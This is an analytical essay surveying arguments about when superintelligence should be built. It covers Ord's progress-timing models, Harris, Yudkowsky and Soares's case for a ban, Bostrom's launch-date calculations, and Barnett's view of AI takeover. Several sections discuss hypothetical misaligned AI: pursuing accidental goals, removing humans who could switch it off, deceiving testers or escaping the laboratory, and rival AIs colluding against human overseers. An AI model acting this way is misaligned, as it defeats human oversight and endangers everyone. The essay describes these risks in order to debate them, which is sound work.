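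If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity only loses a year at today's quality. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since you reach the great songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

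A delay does the reverse. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the effect depends only on the value of a year now and, if the end date is fixed, the value of a year at the end. The next table uses invented values of 1 for a year now and 10 for a final year.

| How humanity ends | One-year advance | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | +9 | −9 |
| At a point that moves with progress | −1 | +1 |

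With these values, speeding up progress is better on average if the chance of a fixed end date is greater than 10 percent. Ord doesn't try to estimate that chance. He argues that people who want to speed up progress need to consider how humanity will end, which they rarely do, but he says he is not arguing that progress is bad.

Bostrom's claim that delay matters little holds whether or not the end of humanity's future moves with progress. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that stars burn out at the same time however fast humanity progresses, so a delay does lose something. But Ord shows that the benefit of reducing existential risk grows with the length of the future, while the loss from delay grows only to the extent that a longer future reaches greater heights. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, moving progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million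 improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. If the end moves with progress, a one-year delay is a net gain, because it adds a year to humanity's future.

A moratorium on superintelligence, however, would delay some kinds of progress more than others. Safety research, political institutions and weapons could all continue to improve while it lasted. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He suggests it may favor moral and institutional progress, perhaps even while delaying technology.

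Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 1,000 per century, so ten more years would add a risk of less than about 1 in 10,000. But if the future would last a billion years, a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing it is as bad as a delay of 100,000 years. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should therefore worry far more about the risk of catastrophe during a ten-year pause than about the delay itself.

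A delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing sent from Earth today can ever reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe are within that distance, and the number we can reach falls every year.

The gradual loss of reachable galaxies gives little reason to hurry. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year, or about four of the roughly 20 billion galaxies still within reach. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 500 million, and losing 1 percent would take about 50 million years at the present rate. These figures assume that the standard model of cosmology is correct. If the expansion of space is not accelerating, the limits on how far humanity can travel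 may not apply.

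## The view that superintelligence settles everything whenever it arrives

For Bostrom, the date of superintelligence matters little because the odds of the final outcome matter far more. Others play down the date because they think superintelligence will decide humanity's fate whether it is built in 2030 or 2080. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a popular version of this view in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a much darker one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harris, Yudkowsky and Soares all still think that what people do beforehand matters a great deal.

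### Harris's two doors

In his TED talk, Harris asks the audience to imagine humanity standing before two doors. Behind the first, computer hardware and software stop improving for good. Harris argues that only something that destroyed civilization as we know it, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid, could stop this progress, because intelligence and automation are so valuable. Behind the second door, people keep improving their machines. Eventually the machines become smarter than their makers and begin to improve themselves, and we could lose control of the process.

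Sam Harris makes three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) presents these as enough to conclude that superintelligence is inevitable. But the first and third show only that it is possible. The claim that it is inevitable depends on the second, which is a prediction about what people will choose to do.

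Harris says that if all three assumptions hold, the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence. Suppose we could measure capability as a single number and superintelligence required a thousandfold increase. If capability doubled every year, that would take about 10 years. At 10 percent a year it would take about 72 years, and at 1 percent about 700. But the argument requires that progress not fade away. If capability doubled in the first year and the percentage gain then halved every year, machines would never become even five times as capable as they are now. Progress has not faded like that in the ten years since the talk.

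Harris also calls it a "total non sequitur" to bring up how far away superintelligence is. He was replying to AI researchers who told the public not to worry because superintelligence was probably 50 or 100 years off. One of them had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris argues that we have no idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely, so 50 years might not be enough. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in 50 years, we would not just count down the months.

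This is an argument for starting work now. Harris asks for something like a Manhattan Project to learn how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with human interests. He never says that a slower pace would be useless. On his own premises, it could help a lot by giving people more time to prepare, even though it may not affect whether superintelligence arrives. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 40 years of work. If it arrives in 50 years, work that starts today will be finished in time, but work that starts in 20 years will not. If it arrives in 15 years, even work that starts today will be too late unless someone slows AI progress.

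Harris himself treats small differences in timing as enormous when he discusses rivalry between countries. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. A country with a six-month lead would then be 500,000 years ahead.

### Between stopping forever and never stopping

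Even a disaster might not end AI research for good, which is the outcome behind Harris's first door. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. If he is right, a war or pandemic that wrecked civilization would probably only delay the research, unless it killed everyone.

The two doors also leave out everything people might do on purpose. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the pace of the whole field, moving people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting certain kinds of work until people are highly confident that they are safe. Only the first requires slower progress in AI generally. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* similarly proposes ruling out superintelligence and uncontrollable general-purpose AI, at least for a while, but building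 many other kinds of AI. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, recommends a framework by Anthony Aguirre under which a system might be autonomous, general or highly intelligent, or perhaps two of these, but never all three.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is behind Harris's second door, because superintelligence does arrive. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verifiable deal to ban runaway self-improvement, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading power over the technology widely and keeping their choices reversible. Even during this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year. Someone who asks only whether superintelligence arrives would put this future in the same category as an all-out race.

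Bostrom concludes that giving up a technology would produce a lasting plateau only if the whole world gave it up permanently, and he is nearly as doubtful as Harris that this could happen. People would have to become unwilling enough to develop the technology that they decided to give it up, and then hold every country to that decision for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to do this without tools such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, which might themselves transform the human condition.

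A ten-year delay needs neither condition. It can end, and it has to bind only those who could otherwise build superintelligence within the ten years. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments could find nearly all of them. In 2025, training a leading AI system took more than 100,000 specialized chips, each using about as much power as an American home. Only a few firms could make such chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made one of the key machines they needed. Hiding the chips inside a mountain would not help much, because running 200,000 of them on diesel generators would require about 20 tank-truck deliveries of fuel a day.

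Such controls would weaken as researchers found ways to train equally capable systems on fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research on better AI algorithms too, and they warn that a halt gets harder every month. Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train, and he thinks going from a seemingly irrelevant version of it to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research. If so, even a strictly enforced limit on chips might not delay superintelligence by much.

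### What people have managed to restrain

People have slowed or stopped many technologies, although Harris said there was "no brake to pull". In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States also strictly regulates new drugs, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe it essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry through regulation. They regret much of this regulation, and think drug regulators kill more people by delaying good medicines than they save by blocking bad ones. But these cases show that governments can hold back technologies that promise large benefits.

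Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume, and voluntarily banned the experiments they considered too dangerous. The pause lasted months, and they used it to work out how to proceed.

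Sharpe adds biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning to the list, but warns that AI would be harder to verify and that the incentives to build it are stronger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program to make them. Nuclear weapons also spread. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and nine countries now have them. But many more could have built them, so controls on nuclear technology probably slowed the spread. These cases are better evidence that superintelligence could be delayed by a decade or two than that it could be prevented forever.

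A delay can also backfire if only one country adopts it. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving both countries less room for safety work when it mattered most. He prefers an international agreement. Another commenter, Larks, replies that China might take a commanding lead and so face less pressure, might slow down because the race had eased, or might have been relying on copying American models. Shulman sees some truth in the last possibility but still expects the gap to close.

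Matthew Barnett, who also commented on the essay, doubts that a race traps anyone. The people who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they can't push the danger onto outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river. He thinks they press on because they estimate the risks and benefits differently from their critics. This would make superintelligence less inevitable, since evidence that changed their minds would also change their behavior. But someone who wrongly thinks the risk is low still exposes everybody to it. If ten companies can build superintelligence and nine hold back, the most optimistic one can still build it.

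### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in full in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They do not claim that superintelligence must kill us however it is built. Under those conditions, though, it would make no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon take aggressive action.

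The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave in a new situation. To succeed at long and difficult tasks, a system has to keep working towards a result despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it keeps finding ways to win whatever its opponent does.

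MIRI argues that training gives developers little control over which goals a system ends up pursuing. Evolution favored humans who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with similarly accidental goals could achieve almost any of them better if it had more resources and if nobody could switch it off or build a rival, so humans would be in its way. MIRI expects it to win any conflict, since a mind that works 10,000 times as fast as ours would do about two hundred years of scientific thinking every week.

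### Partial success, second tries and bargains

Many people hope for something in between, such as an AI that cares about us a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that behaving well 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent good. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so makes everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this particular outcome, but use it to argue that a small gap in an AI's values can ruin the whole result once the AI is powerful enough to get exactly what it aims for.

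They also consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". With roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, that would be 20 galaxies, but the AI would still have to interpret the phrase. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Its other goals might also interfere, just as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites.

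*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* makes a more hopeful comparison. Humans care a little about what cows want, even though cows are powerless. We kill them when it serves another goal, but not for arbitrarily small reasons. If AIs cared about us in the same way, sparing humanity might take so few resources that they would do it. Both sides extrapolate from humans, and neither has an example of a mind that could reshape the world as it liked.

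Whose lives we count affects how much this dispute matters. A future in which an AI used a billionth of its resources to keep today's people alive and comfortable could be very good on a person-affecting view, but on an impersonal view it might be hardly better than extinction. In the invented units used earlier, where a flourishing future is worth 100, that fraction would be worth a ten-millionth of a unit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to so little would itself be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

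MIRI rules out a second try because the first failure would kill the people who might learn from it. Engineers normally improve a technology by watching it fail and fixing the fault. They can do this with weak AI systems, but MIRI argues that we can learn little from a weak system's good behavior about a system that could actually take over. Similarly, you would learn nothing about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching.

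Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a clean break between AIs that are weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation of AI might help make the next one safe. But gradual progress would not remove the problem entirely, because some system would still be the first that could take over. Joe Carlsmith, who criticizes the book's argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also accepts that developers must get some things right on the "first safety-critical try". Gradual progress helps to the extent that the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Even then, errors can build up. If each step from one generation to the next had a 98 percent chance of preserving safety (an invented figure), the chance of preserving it through ten steps would be only about 82 percent.

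The last hope is that AIs will find it worthwhile to bargain with us or keep one another in check. Economists have long known that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only while trade benefits the stronger party more than force or replacement would, and notes that people turned surplus horses into glue after the automobile was invented. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that rival AIs would side with each other against humans once capable enough. Kraus thinks that preventing widespread collusion might not require the AIs to be perfectly aligned.

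### Why they still want time

Yudkowsky and Soares think delaying superintelligence could do more than postpone everyone's death, because they think whether it kills everyone depends on how people build it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, only far beyond what researchers can do now. They would use the delay to develop ways to design an AI whose goals its makers understand. This might take decades, and MIRI says it could easily take several generations of researchers.

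Yudkowsky and Soares also want better researchers. They think their most promising idea is to use biotechnology to make some people smarter than Einstein, since such people might be able to tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They admit it's very uncertain whether this would work, and recommend pursuing other approaches too.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, whether it happens in 2028 or 2048, but superintelligence may turn out to be wonderful if people first learn how to build it properly. A delay helps by giving people time to learn this. If researchers learned nothing, forty extra years would not improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call "now or never" a false dichotomy. Some people object that going without superintelligence is also deadly, because people will keep dying of diseases it could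 have cured. The two reply that rushing ahead would kill the same people.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban that is narrower than Harris's first door. People could keep using today's chatbots, and the two would allow medical AI as long as it had proper oversight and did not become dangerously general. MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", meaning the inspections, chip tracking and agreed procedures that governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects.

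### How sure do we have to be?

Many critics of the book share the authors' worry but not their certainty. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and says that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which concerns that review, Collier says that the authors tried to show that current techniques will necessarily fail, when they could have argued that the techniques might fail. Collier would agree that the chance of us all dying is unacceptably high.

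Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but isn't. MIRI answers that nobody can fully test a theory of alignment without giving a superintelligence the power to take over, and that if the theory were wrong, the test would kill us. This explains the lack of direct evidence, but it doesn't justify being more than 90 percent sure that everyone would die.

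Kraus argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He thinks AI systems might become good enough to help with alignment while still being safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an earlier stage when AI could help safely. He also notes that developers could make a takeover harder by improving security at companies and laboratories and by using other AI systems to watch for signs of malice.

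In the book's fictional takeover story, an AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus considered this implausible in December 2025. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees published a statement, which suggests that the real world is already more alarmed than the one in the story. That alarm may not be enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity responds well to shocks. But if humanity does respond, the years before superintelligence could change what happens when it arrives.

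In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argues that people don't need to accept its full thesis to reject an AI race. The defender reasons that few people could be more than 90 percent confident that everything in such a race would go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose answers appear alongside, says he too expects humanity to spoil the future, even if alignment goes fine. But he wants society to have more options, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares come closer than he does to relying on a single plan.

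How certain they are matters most when a policy is itself dangerous. Suppose that enforcing a worldwide ban carried a 5 percent chance of a war that permanently ended civilization. That number is invented, as are the others in this table.

| | Survival if companies build it now | Survival if they build it after a successful ban | Survival with the ban, including the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
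| Someone close to Yudkowsky and Soares | 5% | 60% | 57% |
| A moderately worried critic | 90% | 93% | 88% |

The first person should readily accept the ban. The second should reject it, despite agreeing that waiting makes superintelligence safer. If diplomats could reduce the risk of war to 1 percent, the ban would raise the second person's estimate of the chance of survival to about 92 percent, and both would support it.

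## The view that going without superintelligence is also fatal

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts from the fact that if nobody ever builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, most of them within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody does. A list of possible outcomes therefore can't treat never building superintelligence as the safe one for people alive today.

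Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will probably die within months without it. The patient might die on the table or live for many more years. They might do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, if they can survive that long. Some other writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

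Bostrom's early 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view throughout. The launch date of superintelligence therefore matters, because anyone who dies before the launch gets none of its benefits.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes people now have an average of 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the same as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

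Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence lengthens the average life if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 2.9 percent, which means a risk below about 97 percent. Even with a 90 percent risk that everyone would die at once, people could expect 140 more years on average.

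The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left, perhaps because it could not stop aging, the limit would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. A commenter on Bostrom's forum version of the paper imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live to be 1,400. That would raise the average by less than five hours, so launching would lengthen the average life only if the risk of killing everyone were below about 1 in 78,000.

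This first model lists only two outcomes of a launch, in which everyone either dies at once or gets the long life. It leaves out failures that some people survive. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so launching could raise life expectancy even if misalignment were certain. Suppose 4 percent of people survived such a launch and went on to live for 1,400 years. The average would be 56 years, which is more than the 40 expected without a launch.

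But survivors might wish they had died. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum commentary, lists this possibility among the paper's biggest weaknesses and offers the permanent, total victory of one's political enemies as an example ordinary voters could imagine. If one failure in ten left everyone alive for 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would fall from 97 to about 88 percent. It would fall further if such failures were more common or worse.

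### Choosing a date

Superintelligence could also be launched later, and in his next model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk during the wait. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Meanwhile, people face a background hazard, the yearly chance of death from causes other than launching superintelligence. Bostrom sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

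The table shows how long people should wait if they want the longest life on average.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
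| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where Bostrom's has 14.3. A reader who programmed the model found the error in Bostrom's table, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If progress cuts it by 1 percent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent. But 2.5 percent of people die in that year, so waiting shortens the average life. If progress cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but within 20 months the risk is down to about 1 percent and further delay can remove little more.

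The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a gain of one-tenth, which easily outweighs the deaths during that year. The gains then shrink. After 9.4 years, the risk of killing everyone is about 19 percent, and the gain from waiting another year would be slightly smaller than the loss from deaths. On this model, people should launch at that point.

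These waits would be longer if the model used the actual death rate. About 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people's deaths are still decades away. A constant hazard of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but more than triples the number of deaths in the first few years. With a hazard of 0.8 percent during the wait, the eight months in the table become roughly ten years. This supports Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the exact numbers. The general pattern holds, but waiting a decade is a very different policy from waiting a few months.

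### Distant years and extra years

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as next year. Many people would value it less, so Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year count about 3 percent less than the one before. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97 to about 44 percent. With a 50 percent risk and 1 percent yearly progress, people should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

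A better life afterwards has the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the 44 percent would rise to about 72 percent, and the 29-year wait would disappear. But even if that life were infinitely good, at 10 percent yearly progress people should still wait while the risk is above about 34 percent, because waiting makes them more likely to reach it.

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this caution by making extra years worth less as a life gets longer. In his main version, doubling a life's length multiplies its value by about 1.67 instead of 2. A 50% chance of the doubled life is worth about 0.83 times as much as the life people already have, so they refuse the coin flip.

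With all three changes, if the initial risk is 50 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is 20.6 percent. If progress is only 1 percent a year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the risk at launch is still 47.9 percent. Bostrom's adjustments for caution are modest, and even a cautious person in this model would sometimes accept nearly even odds of human extinction.

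### A pause just before launch

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, study how it fails and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

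In one of his eight scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year while they do. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, then 25 percent for a year, then 10 percent for five years. If the risk today is 50 percent, it is about 30 percent when the system is ready. The first three and a half months of the pause reduce it to 21 percent, and the next year to 15 percent. Another year would only reduce it to 14 percent, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

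If researchers learn fastest during the pause, it can make sense to reach it quickly, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and developers could have the system immediately instead of in five years. Bostrom's model then favors building it now, pausing for 1.3 years and launching at a risk of about 10.5 percent. Without the acceleration, the best time to launch would be four years later, at a risk of about 8 percent. The earlier launch adds roughly two percentage points to the risk of extinction, but at the model's high death rate, nearly a tenth of the people now alive would die during those four years.

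The strategy relies on the model's assumption that a catastrophe can happen only when the system is launched. If a superintelligence could deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory, some of the danger would exist as soon as the system did, and hurrying towards the pause would bring that danger forward. The developer also has to be able to stop. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has over its competitors is a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need their cooperation. He warns that badly designed pauses can do more harm than good.

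The best pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If new medicines cut that rate to the level expected after launch, the 1.3-year pause in the first example would become 6.1 years. Some readers complain that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicines are without superintelligence. In his replies, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify waiting longer. He adds that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for freezing.

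### Letting tests decide

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the person choosing the date doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk today is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Once the system exists, researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 5 percent risk passes 95 percent of the time and one with an 80 percent risk passes 20 percent. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, a single pass would raise the chance that the system was the safer one from 50 to 83 percent.

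Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They still reduce the risk in the five-year scenario above. Without tests, the best pause is 1.5 years and the average risk at launch is 15.1 percent. With tests, the average pause is about three years and the risk falls to 11.5 percent.

Testing can shorten the wait before launch. In a scenario where the system exists from the start, testing reduces the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are still better off overall, because they can launch sooner if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing.

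When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results, so nobody can know the launch date in advance. Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on what they find.

### Who should decide, and for whom

Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have less time to wait for superintelligence, and that people with miserable lives have less to lose. Both groups should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier date.

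This changes if people gain little from living beyond about 70. The old would then have little to gain or lose from a launch, but the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks long life seems unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

None of these models include people who haven't been born yet, though they are the largest group with an interest in the outcome. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper calculated that people could wait much longer if they were willing to give up just a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 more years to live. If they settled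 for 1,008, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk from launching AGI than humanity as a whole should. It weighs that risk against the dangers that build up while humanity waits, and concludes that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

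In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom has left out most of what people care about. Bostrom does consider love for one's family, but he argues that older people's concern for their grandchildren and younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that he cares about future generations, who are not included in the calculation. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to be 1,000.

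Bostrom never mentions consent, and Haggstrom thinks this omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Patients agree to surgery for themselves, but whoever launches superintelligence also exposes everyone else to the risk. Haggstrom wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, since that requirement would amount to a ban.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular ethical view, which Bostrom need not share. Some forum readers complain that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people do not count.

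Bostrom replies that the paper's title already limits it to existing people, and that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. In earlier papers he did this for the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions. This is a fair defense of the calculations, which he says in the paper do not by themselves support any particular policy, but a weaker defense of the slogan, which readers can easily take as advice.

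### Killing most people to save a few

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom explains that the risk *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In another objection, a forum reader responded to this footnote by proposing a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent another 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call this deal monstrous, but by the go/no-go calculation it is exactly as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

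The reader then argues that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the deal, because the deal would leave about 240 million people to have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone supports the same ranking. Someone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the deal to the gamble, even if they find the deal horrifying.

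Bostrom answers that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and he added the later models because the first leaves out so much. He also sees a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue. The killing would also divide people into a few lucky survivors and a great many victims, which is bad in itself if equal outcomes matter.

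The reader accepts the point about the 97 percent but thinks the objection also applies to the models with a launch date. For instance, with a 50 percent risk today and 5 percent yearly progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The matching deal would kill almost a third of humanity. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and taking a risk may explain why the deal seems worse than the gamble. But the distinction doesn't make a 32 percent risk of extinction acceptable, and we can't settle whether it is by calculating average lifespans.

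### Would an AI takeover end everything of value?

Matthew Barnett challenges the impersonal case for delay, which assumes that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value. He agrees that a giant asteroid would do this, because it would leave no civilization behind. But if AIs killed or permanently disempowered humanity, they might build their own civilization and spread through the galaxy. If they were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives too.

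Barnett compares a takeover to the way each generation dies and another replaces it. He still thinks the death of everyone now alive would be a terrible disaster for them. But they also have the most to gain from new medicine, so he thinks speeding up AI is in their interest if the risk of extinction is low, for example below 15 percent. He agrees that they should want a delay if the risk is above 50 percent. In his view, people who would delay AI even when the risk is small are usually relying on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism does not support.

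His argument keeps the list of end states but disputes the value of one of them. "AI takes over" could mean a galaxy full of happy minds or one full of unconscious machines. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already allows for this difference because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, not just humans. Under that definition, a future of unconscious machines would be an existential catastrophe, but a flourishing AI civilization might not be.

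We can use the earlier invented numbers to see how much depends on this value. Suppose that a ten-year delay raises the chance of a flourishing human future from 80 to 85 percent, that such a future is worth 100 units, and that the delay itself loses 0.01 units regardless of who ends up in charge.

| Value of a future under AI control (invented) | Net benefit of waiting ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.99 units |
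| 50 | 2.49 units |
| 90 | 0.49 units |
| 100 | −0.01 units |

On the impersonal view, waiting remains worthwhile unless the AI future is worth at least 99.8 units. Barnett therefore has to show that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one, or better, on average across all the ways a takeover might go, and not just that it would have a great deal of value.

Barnett argues that we have no good reason to expect less of an AI civilization than of ours. It might be much better or much worse, and he thinks we should suspend judgment until there is stronger evidence. He grants that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness, cause immense suffering or care less than humans do about what utilitarians value, but he says supporters of delay rarely make that case in any detail.

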